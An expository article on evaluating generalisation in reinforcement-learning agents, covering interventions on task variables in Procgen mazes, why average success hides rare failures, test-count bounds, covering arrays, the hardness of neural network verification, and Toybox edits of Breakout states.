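# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent generalises by intervening on task variables

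## Task classes, test distributions and interventions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Researchers usually judge a trained agent by the share of sampled test tasks that it solves. That average can be high even when the agent fails on nearly every task of a particular kind. To look for such failures, a tester can vary one feature of the task, such as the goal's location, while keeping the rest fixed, and record how often the agent succeeds at each value.

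Maze is one of sixteen games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The agent controls a mouse that must find the only piece of cheese in a maze. At each step, the agent observes an image of the maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. It earns a reward when the mouse reaches the cheese. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

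Return is hard to compare across different tasks. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out that a slightly heavier torso changes a simulated robot's energy use, and so its reward, but not what it means to walk 20 metres. They therefore measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a stated goal. For the mouse, this success rate is the share of mazes in which it finds the cheese.

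### The task class and the test distribution

In the standard formalism, each maze is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, the cells where the mouse can stand), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the contextual MDP for a family of mazes in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no further training on the test tasks.

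The contextual MDP adds a context c, which belongs to a set C and stays the same during an episode. The transitions, reward, starting state and observations may all depend on c; only the set of actions may not. Fixing c gives one ordinary MDP, written M_c, which is one level of the game. For the mouse, c could be the vector (maze size, wall layout, start cell, goal cell), where each entry is a task variable. The task class is the family of all M_c with c in C, which here means every maze in which the mouse ought to find the cheese.

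The test distribution p(c) is a separate object. It gives the probability with which a generator draws each level, and the usual score of a policy π is an average over it:

R(π, M) = E over c ~ p(c) of R(π, M_c).

The task class C is the set of levels that count towards the score, and the distribution p(c) determines the weight of each one. The Maze generator of Cobbe and colleagues draws the size uniformly between 3×3 and 25×25. Since there are vastly more mazes of the largest size than of the smallest, any particular small maze appears far more often than any particular large one. If a different generator favoured large mazes, the same agent might score much lower even though the task class was unchanged.

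Evaluators must choose how much weight to give rare tasks, and the early literature based that weight on the task distribution. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues paired a set of environments with a distribution over them, and treated the pair as a specification of the generality the designer wants. They call an agent that does badly on unlikely environments "fit, not overfit". This is reasonable if the distribution reflects how often each task will come up in use, but much less so if it is a by-product of how someone programmed a maze generator. Whiteson and colleagues partly recognised this problem, and proposed keeping the distribution secret from the agent's designer when it only approximates the real target.

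How the context is represented also matters. In Procgen, c is a seed, a number that fixes all of the generator's random choices at once, so a researcher can't use it to move the cheese while keeping the maze the same. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks that use only procedural generation limit the precision of research for this kind of reason, and recommend combining generation with variables that the researcher controls.

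### How held-out levels became the usual test

Early research in deep reinforcement learning, which uses multi-layer neural networks, mostly had no separate test. In 2018, Packer and colleagues wrote that researchers still commonly trained and evaluated their algorithms on one fixed environment. Whiteson and colleagues had described the danger in 2011 and called it environment overfitting. It occurs when designers customise a learning method to the environment used to evaluate it, and the method then does poorly in other environments for which they intended it. In their extreme example, an entry for Mountain Car, a standard exercise, contains the best policy from the start and so beats every competitor that has to learn. They proposed drawing a fresh environment for each test trial.

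Scores on Atari games, a standard benchmark, could be misleading. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recall that Brute, an algorithm that optimises a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the game, once outperformed the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness at test time, for example by varying the starting position or occasionally making the game repeat the agent's previous action.

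Zhang and colleagues checked whether such measures work. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated mazes and tested them on a separate set. All the agents reached the optimal training reward, but their test rewards varied widely, and those trained on only 10 mazes did badly throughout. In a second experiment, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes. When the flip probability was one half, there was no general rule to learn, but the agents still memorised many mazes. The added randomness did not reliably prevent or even detect this overfitting.

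Other groups used the same method in the same year. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied it to continuous-control tasks such as simulated robots. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises the method as splitting the random seeds into a training set and a test set, then comparing average return on the two.

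Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, then made the comparison on a large scale. They wrote CoinRun, a platform game whose generator can supply as many levels as anyone wants, and a maze game, RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it. In each game they trained agents on level sets of different sizes and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The maze results, averaged over three runs, show the gap closing as the training set grows:

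| Training mazes | Success on training mazes | Success on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| 32,000 | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Procgen set a fixed protocol in which an agent trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 at the easy setting, and is tested on the full distribution of levels. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues wrote that almost all other benchmarks had the same structure.

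Such a split measures the generalisation gap, which is average return on the training levels minus average return on the test levels. A large gap is good evidence that the agent has memorised levels, but a small gap is weaker evidence of competence. An agent that moves at random also has a gap near zero, so one has to read the gap together with the test score. With 128,000 training mazes, both the gap and the test score look excellent, and they show that the policy carries over to new mazes from the same generator.

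Testing on held-out levels has two limitations. The test score is still an average over p(c), so it does not show where the agent still fails. Any regularity in the level generator also appears in both the training and test levels. In CoinRun, for example, the agent always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that ran to the right end and ignored the coin would score the same on held-out levels as one that sought it. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the traditional split is misleading in reinforcement learning because the policy determines what experience the agent gathers. They sort test states by whether the agent could have reached them.

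One partial answer is to change the test distribution. Packer and colleagues varied physical parameters such as mass and friction, first within a box around the default values and then in more extreme ranges outside it. For PPO, a widely used training algorithm, mean success over six tasks was 78% when the parameters stayed at their defaults in both training and test, 71% when both drew from the box, and 48% on a combined score for test ranges that differed from those in training. The choice of distribution therefore matters a great deal. But the 71% and the 48% again come from random draws in which several parameters change together, so one cannot tell from them which parameter caused the failures or at what value.

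### Setting a variable and observing it

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The notation do(X = x) comes from the study of causation. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, explains it with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm if someone observes it, but not if someone has forced the needle down. Ordinary conditional probability, P(storm | reading = x), covers only the observed reading.

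Each variable in a causal model has a mechanism that computes it from its causes and random noise. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves the others unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a substitution in a program. That description is almost literal for level generators, which are programs that draw some task variables first and then draw others based on their values. To carry out do(goal = x), the tester sets the goal to x instead of running the line that picks it, and runs the rest of the program as before.

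Suppose a generator makes small and large mazes equally often. In small mazes it puts the cheese in the top right corner nine times out of ten and in the centre otherwise; in large mazes it does the reverse. The mouse always succeeds in small mazes. In large ones it reaches the centre 90% of the time and the corner only 10% of the time. Write s(size, x) for its success rate at a given size and goal location. Then

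success given goal = x: the sum over sizes of P(size | goal = x) · s(size, x)

success under do(goal = x): the sum over sizes of P(size) · s(size, x)

The two sums use the same success rates but different weights. Nine in ten sampled mazes with the cheese in the corner are small, because the generator tends to put the cheese there when the maze is small. Under the intervention, half the mazes are small.

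| Goal location | Small mazes | Large mazes | Given goal = x | Under do(goal = x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 100% | 10% | 91% | 55% |
| Centre | 100% | 90% | 91% | 95% |

An interventional test sets one or more task variables, controls the others and reports success at each value. Setting the goal location shows a 40-point difference in success between the two locations. A tester who only sorted the sampled results by location would miss it and conclude that location makes no difference, because success is 91% for both locations, the same as the overall average. Setting the size as well, with do(size = large, goal = corner), isolates the failure. The agent succeeds in 10% of these mazes, which make up one in twenty of the generator's draws.

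Maze size is a confounder here, a common cause of the goal's location and the mouse's success. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) gives the general rule that the two quantities differ whenever there is an uncontrolled confounder. Real generators contain many confounders. CoinRun's generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections in a level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles, so levels with more sections are likely to differ in their obstacles too. In Leaper, a Procgen game about crossing roads and rivers, the generator deliberately correlates the number of road lanes with the number of water lanes. Even placing the cheese uniformly at random links its position to maze size if the position is recorded by counting cells from a corner. Ignoring walls, a given cell near that corner holds the cheese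 with probability 1/9 in a 3×3 maze but only 1/625 in a 25×25 maze.

If the generator draws every task variable independently, as Packer and colleagues did with their physical parameters, the success rate conditional on a variable's value equals the success rate when the tester sets that value. The tester could then estimate it by sorting a large enough sample of tasks by that variable, and intervention has only practical advantages, chiefly that the tester need not wait for rare values to turn up. If the generator never produces a value, such as a coin at the left end of a CoinRun level, the conditional success rate is undefined, but the tester can still put the coin there and measure how often the agent succeeds.

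Pearl shows that intervening on a variable changes only what lies causally downstream of it, but in a maze that includes a good deal. Moving the cheese also changes its distance from the mouse, so a tester who wants to study location alone must compare goals at similar distances. Some combinations of values are impossible, such as a 5×5 maze with cheese in the twentieth column. The tester also needs access to the variables. Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020) built *CausalWorld*, a simulated robot benchmark that provides this access through do() commands for block size, mass, colour and many other variables. They noted that earlier experiments had mostly assigned such variables at random.

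An interventional test of generalisation examines the values of the task variables at which a single trained policy succeeds. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) use "interventional robustness" for something different, a property of a training procedure. They train several agents in the same way except for incidental features such as the random seed, alter the state of an Atari game, for example by removing a shelter in Space Invaders, and measure how similar the agents' actions then are. The measure does not depend on how well the agents play, so ten agents with ten different winning strategies would almost certainly get a low score. In the experiments, one algorithm produced agents that acted very similarly but all played badly.

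## What an average can show, and why every task cannot be tested

Average success combines how well the agent does on each kind of task with how often the generator produces that kind. Suppose a tester divides the task class into regions that do not overlap, such as the possible goal cells in a maze. Then

average success = the sum over regions of P(region) · s(region)

Here P(region) is the probability that a sampled test falls in the region, and s(region) is the agent's success rate there. A region with a small probability barely affects the average, however badly the agent does in it.

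Suppose a maze has 100 possible goal cells, ten of them in a far corner, and the generator puts the goal in one of those ten only 1% of the time. The agent succeeds in 99% of attempts when the goal is elsewhere and never when it is in the corner. Its average success rate on the test distribution is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0, or about 98%. If all 100 cells counted equally, the average would be 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0, or about 89%. An agent that makes occasional mistakes everywhere could get either average, so neither shows that this agent always fails in a tenth of the cells.

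A sample of 500 tests would contain about five goals in the corner, and the agent would fail all five. It would also fail about five of the other 495. A tester could easily attribute these ten failures to bad luck. Noting the goal cell of each failure would help, because half of the failures would come from one small area. But the evidence would still be limited, because if the ten corner cells are equally likely, each comes up in 0.1% of draws, and on average six of them would not appear in the sample.

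Now suppose the tester sets the goal to each cell in turn and runs the agent ten times per cell. The agent fails all 100 runs in the corner, while most other cells show ten successes and a few show nine. If the agent's true success rate in a cell were 99%, it would fail ten times in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰, so chance can't explain the result. The original 500 runs would also have been enough if spread evenly, because five runs per cell gives 50 runs in the corner instead of about five.

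### From success per cell to an average, and back

An average does limit how badly an agent can do in a region, but only if the region is common. The failures in a region are part of all the failures, so

P(region) · (1 − s(region)) ≤ 1 − average success

If an agent's average success rate is 98%, it can still fail up to 20% of the time in a region of the task space that receives 10% of the draws, and every time in a region that receives 2% or less.

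Success per cell is more informative, because it yields the average for any distribution of goals. If a new use puts the goal in cell g with probability q(g), the new average is the sum over cells of q(g) · s(g). The reverse calculation is impossible, since one average is a single equation with 100 unknowns. For instance, an agent that succeeds 98.01% of the time in every cell has exactly the same test average as the agent that fails in the corner:

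| Where the goals are | Agent that fails in the corner | Agent that is equally good everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in the corner, as in the test | 98% | 98% |
| 10% in the corner, all cells equal | 89% | 98% |
| 50% in the corner | 50% | 98% |

This reweighting assumes that only the distribution of goals changes. Each s(g) is itself an average over wall layouts, start cells and whatever else the tester left to vary. If the new use also has larger mazes, each s(g) may change, so the tester needs success rates for combinations of maze size and goal.

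If the goal cell was recorded in each run, a tester can also reweight the results of ordinary random tests, as in importance sampling. In the example, however, the estimate for the corner would then depend on about five runs, and reweighting cannot provide results for a cell where the goal never appeared.

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Beyond Value* about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. A systematic error in the model may not visibly change the expected value over a set of test scenarios, but still cause rare but serious failures after deployment.

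### How many random tests it takes to rule out a failure

Let ε be the probability that the agent fails a randomly drawn test. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it does pass all n, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of ε for which such a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

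The approximation holds because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Conversely, ruling out a failure rate of ε takes about 3/ε tests, all of which must succeed.

| Tests, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The first row also applies to a single cell in the maze. Ten runs are enough to reveal a cell where the agent always fails, but ten successes in a cell do not establish that the agent succeeds there 99% of the time.

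Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that detecting a failure that occurs with probability ε per episode takes at least 1/ε random episodes. They derive this from the chance of seeing no failure in c/ε episodes, (1 − ε)^(c/ε), which approaches e^(−c) as ε shrinks. That chance is about 37% after 1/ε episodes, 14% after 2/ε and 5% after 3/ε. In their example, a carmaker considers one accident to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 random tests would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

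Tests on physical robots usually use far fewer runs. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that robot policies are commonly evaluated with fewer than 50. Even if all 50 runs succeeded, the result would still be consistent with a policy that fails one run in 18. The bound also requires independent runs and constant conditions. Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions in advance. These assumptions fail if a tester continues until the results look good, or keeps testing until sunset while the light changes.

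The same arithmetic gives the number of random tests needed to reach a region at least once. In the 100-cell maze, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of at least one goal in the corner, and about 3,000 give the same chance for one particular corner cell. A tester who sets the goal's position can test that cell in one run.

Random sampling is much better at estimating the average itself. Uesato and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For tests that end in success or failure, the true failure rate is at most ε above the observed rate with probability 1 − δ if

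n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 600 tests. This number does not depend on the size of the task class, so it is enough for a hundred levels or a hundred billion. But the whole corner of the example maze accounts for only one percentage point, which is less than the margin.

If some failures are worse than others, even the average takes many more tests to estimate. When the maximum loss is a instead of 1, the required number of tests grows by a factor of a². In the car example, a crash cancels out the value of 100 million miles of good driving, so the formula gives 10¹⁶ times as many trips.

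### The mean, the minimum and the worst α%

The simplest alternative to the mean is the minimum, the success rate on the agent's worst level. It is correctly zero for the agent that fails in the corner. But it would also be zero if the agent failed in only one cell, so it does not measure how much of the task class is affected.

The minimum is also hard to measure. The lowest success rate in a sample of levels may be far above the lowest in the whole class, because the sample may not include the worst levels. When each level gets only a few runs, chance tends to make the lowest observed rate fall below the true minimum of the levels tested. If an agent's true success rate is 99% in each of 100 cells, and a tester runs it ten times per cell, the lowest observed rate will almost certainly be 90% or less.

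Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a measure between the mean and the minimum. They sample 10,000 random levels that the agent could in principle solve and run the agent for 10 episodes on each. They then pick the α% of levels on which it did worst, run it again on those, and report its average success in the new runs. At α = 100% this is the mean over the sampled levels, and as α shrinks it approaches the minimum. The equivalent measure in finance is called conditional value at risk.

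The second set of runs corrects for a selection effect. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level, it will still do badly on some levels by chance over ten episodes, and the worst 1% of 10,000 levels will show an average success rate of about 58%. When the agent tries those levels again, the average returns to 90%, its true rate. A smaller error remains. Some levels were selected only because the agent was unlucky on them, and some truly bad ones were missed, so the reported figure tends to be somewhat higher than the agent's true success rate on its worst α% of levels.

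Levels that no agent could solve have to be excluded. Every agent scores zero when walls cut off the goal, so including these levels would make the minimum score zero for every agent and displace informative levels from the worst α%. In a maze, a simple path search shows whether the goal is reachable, but many other tasks have no such quick check.

Rutherford and colleagues used the measure to compare ways of choosing training levels. In JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot finds its way to a goal using laser range readings, all the methods had similar mean success. But their own method, which concentrates training on levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, did better than the established ones on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks, most methods scored about the same on hand-designed test mazes but differed on the worst levels. The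 same researchers designed both the winning method and the measure, which may be a reason to discount the ranking somewhat, but agents with similar averages did differ in how badly they failed.

The worst α% still depends on the distribution of levels. For the agent that fails in the corner, the results are:

| Summary | Goals drawn as in the test | All cells equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98% | 89% |
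| Worst 20% | 94% | 50% |
| Worst 10% | 89% | 0% |
| Worst 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

If the generator rarely puts the goal in the corner, only a small α will reveal the failure, and if it never does, no α will. The measure also doesn't show where an agent fails, so two agents could both score zero on their worst 10% of levels while failing in opposite corners of the maze. Rutherford and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing methods on each level and counting how many levels one method solved more often than another. A tester would still have to compare success rates across goal locations to connect the failures to the goal's location.

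### When the mean is the right number

Average success is the right measure for choosing between agents if tasks in use come from the same distribution as the test and every failure is equally bad. Whiteson and colleagues took this position. The agent that fails in the corner will complete about 980 of every 1,000 tasks, while an agent that succeeds 97% of the time in every cell will complete about 970. The second agent has a far higher success rate in its worst cell, but a user who chose it would complete about ten fewer tasks in every thousand.

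The argument holds only as far as the test distribution resembles the tasks in use. Success rates per cell can be used to calculate how large a difference would matter. If a share c of the goals is in the corner, the agent's average is 0.99 × (1 − c), which drops below 90% once c exceeds about 9%. A user who is confident that the share will stay near 1% can ignore the corner. That confidence would be hard to justify for most generators in this field, because their probabilities do not come from real use. Lam and colleagues likewise say that evaluation by expected value offers limited evidence about performance beyond the test distribution.

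The other condition is that all failures are equally serious. This does not hold in the carmaker example, where one accident outweighs millions of safe miles. It can also fail to hold when the same person meets the same task repeatedly. If one user in a hundred always has the goal in the corner, that user's robot never works, even though average success over all users is still 98%.

Researchers often want to know whether the agent has learned to solve mazes in general. A high average is only weak evidence for that claim about the whole task class. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues found that maze agents with human-level average performance could fail to find the goal even in surprisingly simple mazes.

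### Why nobody can run every level

If averages can hide failures, the obvious remedy is to run every level. Even for small mazes there are far too many. A 5×5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, and each pair has either a wall or a passage between its cells. A maze without loops, in which exactly one route connects any two cells, has 24 passages. Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the number of such mazes:

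| Grid | Mazes without loops |
|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 |
| 3×3 | 192 |
| 4×4 | 100,352 |
| 5×5 | 557,568,000 |
| 6×6 | about 3.3 × 10¹³ |

In the 2×2 case, the four cells form a ring with four possible passages, and closing any one of them removes the loop.

In a 5×5 maze, the start can be any of 25 cells and the goal any of the other 24, which makes 600 combinations. Together with the possible wall layouts, these give about 3.3 × 10¹¹ levels. Running each level once at a thousand episodes per second would take more than ten years, and doing the same for a 6×6 maze would take more than a million years.

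Symmetry would reduce the work only slightly. Rotating and reflecting a square maze gives at most eight versions of it, so a tester could run about an eighth of the levels if the agent treated all eight versions alike. But whether it does is one of the things the test should establish. Lam and colleagues found that this assumption failed for an agent trained on a strategy game with two equivalent lanes, top and bottom. Swapping the lanes in the input did not always swap them in the agent's prediction of what would happen next.

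Games can have even more configurations to test than mazes. In the Atari game Amidar, the player moves along a network of 88 line segments, filling them in while avoiding enemies. Each segment is either filled or not, which gives 2⁸⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10²⁶, not counting the positions of the player and the enemies.

A continuous variable, such as friction or the exact position of a block, has infinitely many values. A tester can try a grid of them, but ten values for each of six variables already make a million combinations. The tester also can't infer what happens between grid points unless success changes gradually. If an agent fails only within a range of friction narrower than the grid spacing, every test may miss that range.

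Testing every level takes even more runs if the game or the policy is random. If both are deterministic, one run per level is enough. Otherwise the 3/n bound applies to each level separately, so ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 runs per level. Testing all the 5×5 mazes this way would take about 10¹⁴ runs.

### Testing one variable completely

A tester can test every value of one variable while holding the others fixed. A 5×5 maze with a fixed start cell has 24 possible goals, and even testing all 600 combinations of start and goal is manageable. If the agent and the maze are deterministic, the results are conclusive for that maze. They do not show how the agent would do in a different maze, so a tester would normally repeat the test in several.

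Four variables with three values each give 81 combinations, but a tester who starts from one baseline and changes one variable at a time needs only nine tests. These tests can miss failures that depend on a combination of changes. The mouse in the earlier example usually failed only when the maze was large and the cheese was in the corner. Starting from a small maze with the cheese in the centre, a tester would see 90% success after changing only the size and 100% after changing only the location, but would never test both changes together.

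Covering arrays address this weakness. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which, for any t of the variables, every combination of their values appears at least once. Strength 2 is also known as pairwise coverage. The following four tests cover all pairs for three variables with two values each, where running every combination would take eight:

| Test | Maze size | Cheese | Start |
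|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Centre | Near the cheese |
| 2 | Small | Corner | Far from the cheese |
| 3 | Large | Centre | Far from the cheese |
| 4 | Large | Corner | Near the cheese |

Test 4 includes the combination of a large maze and a corner, and the mouse will fail it nine times out of ten.

The savings grow quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every combination of values for any two variables. In the first test, every variable takes its first value. Each variable then takes its second value in three of the other five tests, and no two variables share the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, which is enough for the ten variables. Any two of these sets overlap, so in some test both variables take their second value. The sets also differ, so each variable takes its second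 value in some test where the other takes its first. The first test covers the remaining case, in which both take their first value.

Pairwise coverage assumes that some pair of values is enough to make the agent fail, whatever the other variables are. If the mouse failed only in large mazes with the cheese in the corner and a distant start, all four tests in the table would miss the failure. An array of strength 3 would catch it, but for three variables with two values each, that means running all eight combinations. In general, an array of strength t for variables with v values each needs at least vᵗ tests.

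The assumption that a failure depends on only a few variables is more doubtful for a neural network than for many ordinary programs, because a policy that receives the whole maze as an image may respond to the detailed arrangement of dozens of walls. The tester also has to choose a few values to represent many, as when "corner" stands for ten different cells.

Agents often fail only some of the time. If a pair of values causes failure in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the failure, and the tester needs nine runs to bring that chance below 5%. A failed test also does not show which pair caused the failure. Test 4 contains three pairs, so the tester must run further levels to identify the one responsible.

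### Why formal verification does not remove the problem

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it might seem to avoid the problem of counting levels. Formal verification of a neural network starts with a specified set of inputs and a specified set of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then either proves that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output or finds a counterexample.

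Much of the research concerns ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function that a standard method called linear programming can check quickly, but n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, and there is reason to doubt that one exists. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes every clause hold, where each clause is three alternatives such as "a or not b or c". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows how to turn any such formula with m clauses into a small ReLU network. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the network's output is the number of clauses that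 hold. Fractional inputs never give a higher output than the zeros and ones they round to, so the output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems and prove that P = NP. Whether P = NP is still an open question, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical consequence that a complete verifier always reaches an answer but may take exponential time, while an incomplete one runs in polynomial time but sometimes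 cannot decide.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even when the network has a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. It can therefore be hard to verify a network's behaviour exactly across the range of just one continuous variable, if the network is deep enough.

An agent also applies its policy repeatedly during an episode. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies whether a network with at most four units per layer, whose output becomes its next input, can reach a given set of states. The question is NP-complete if the number of steps allowed is comparable to the size of the problem. If the limit can be exponentially larger, the question is complete for NEXP, a much harder class. Without a limit, no algorithm can answer it in every case.

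In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) argued that going through all the linear pieces of a network is essentially the fastest way to verify it, but this result recently lost its support. The number of pieces can grow as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of units per layer, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. For a 64×64 colour image, d is 12,288.

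Their claim of optimality assumed the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true but now need another proof. The NP-hardness of verification does not depend on the hypothesis.

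The new algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

All of these are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that adding a little random noise to the weights does not guarantee that the hard cases disappear, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The difficulty therefore does not come only from finely tuned weights. But he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and verification competitions have recorded steady progress.

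When testing generalisation, stating what to prove is often harder than finding enough computing time to prove it. Verifiers usually take a set of inputs described by linear constraints, such as all images whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount from those of a given image. Most of these images do not show a different maze. Moving the cheese changes a few pixels by a large amount, and the set of all images that show a solvable maze has no simple description with linear constraints.

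The desired property also concerns a whole episode, so to prove that the mouse reaches the cheese, a verifier needs both the policy and a mathematical model of the game. Vincent and colleagues note that formal methods for robots typically place strict limits on the structure and complexity of both. Where these limits are acceptable, the methods can prove, for example, that a controller will bring a robot to its target without entering a forbidden area. The proof covers only the situations in the model, and it is only as reliable as the model's description of how the robot and its surroundings behave.

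## Changing the state of a game: Breakout, Amidar and Atari variants

To set a task variable, a tester needs access to the program that runs the task. For a long time, testers had almost no such access to Atari games. Researchers run these games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which emulates the Atari 2600 console and executes the original game files. ALE provides the screen image and the console's memory, which is 1,024 unlabelled bits. A tester who wants to remove a brick or move an enemy must first work out which bits record it. Some features cannot be changed this way because they are not stored in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the ladder positions in Kangaroo, a climbing game.

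Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, avoided the problem by rewriting Atari games from scratch. In Toybox, the state of a game is ordinary labelled data, such as the ball's position and the bricks that remain. A tester can pause a game at any moment, export the state, edit it and let a trained agent continue from there. Because the new code does not match the original exactly, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on each game, and found broadly similar scores and rankings to those in ALE. Small differences from the original matter little for the tests, which compare how one agent plays from edited and unedited states of the same program.

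Even with full access, an edit may not last. The enemies in Amidar seem to follow a table that gives their position at each time step. If a tester moves an enemy, the game returns it to its usual route at the next step. To keep the enemy elsewhere, the tester has to replace the rule that moves it, just as do(X = x) replaces the mechanism for X.

### Breakout with one brick left

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. Each level has 108 bricks worth a total of 432 points, and the player wins by clearing two identical levels. Foley and colleagues used PPO to train one agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million. The first averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86) and the second averaged 777 (standard deviation 154). The second agent's average was 90% of the maximum score, so by the usual measure it had nearly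 mastered the game.

From such a score, a reader might conclude that the agent can clear any remaining brick, return the ball from any angle, and look for chances to tunnel through the wall. Foley and colleagues tested all three. They gave each agent 30 trials per condition, with one life and a time limit equal to four minutes of human play. Losing the ball or running out of time counted as a failure.

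The researchers first left one brick standing, at each position in turn. Anyone who clears a level faces a board like this. The median time to hit the brick ranged from about 20 steps to about 400, depending on which brick it was, with no obvious pattern. Some bricks may be harder to hit, but the researchers had expected the times to be symmetrical across the wall, and the times weren't. The 50-million-step agent cleared many more bricks quickly, though its slowest bricks took as long as the other agent's.

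Foley and colleagues suggest several explanations, but the test can't distinguish between them. Some bricks may rarely have been the last one left during training, the agents may have memorised a sequence of actions, or they may have learned only to keep the ball in play without aiming it.

The agents did much better when the researchers changed the ball's launch angle. They coped with most angles, including some they may never have met in training. The 50-million-step agent cleared the whole level in at least one of its 30 trials from every angle except the horizontal, where the ball bounces between the side walls forever and no player could score. It had some trouble with vertical launches, because it sometimes kept hitting the ball straight up from the centre of the paddle and made no progress.

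However, clearing the level once in 30 trials is an easy criterion to meet. An agent with only a 10% chance of clearing it in each trial would meet the criterion about 96% of the time. Scores varied a lot between trials, so the test is better evidence that the agent can return balls from unfamiliar angles than that it does so reliably.

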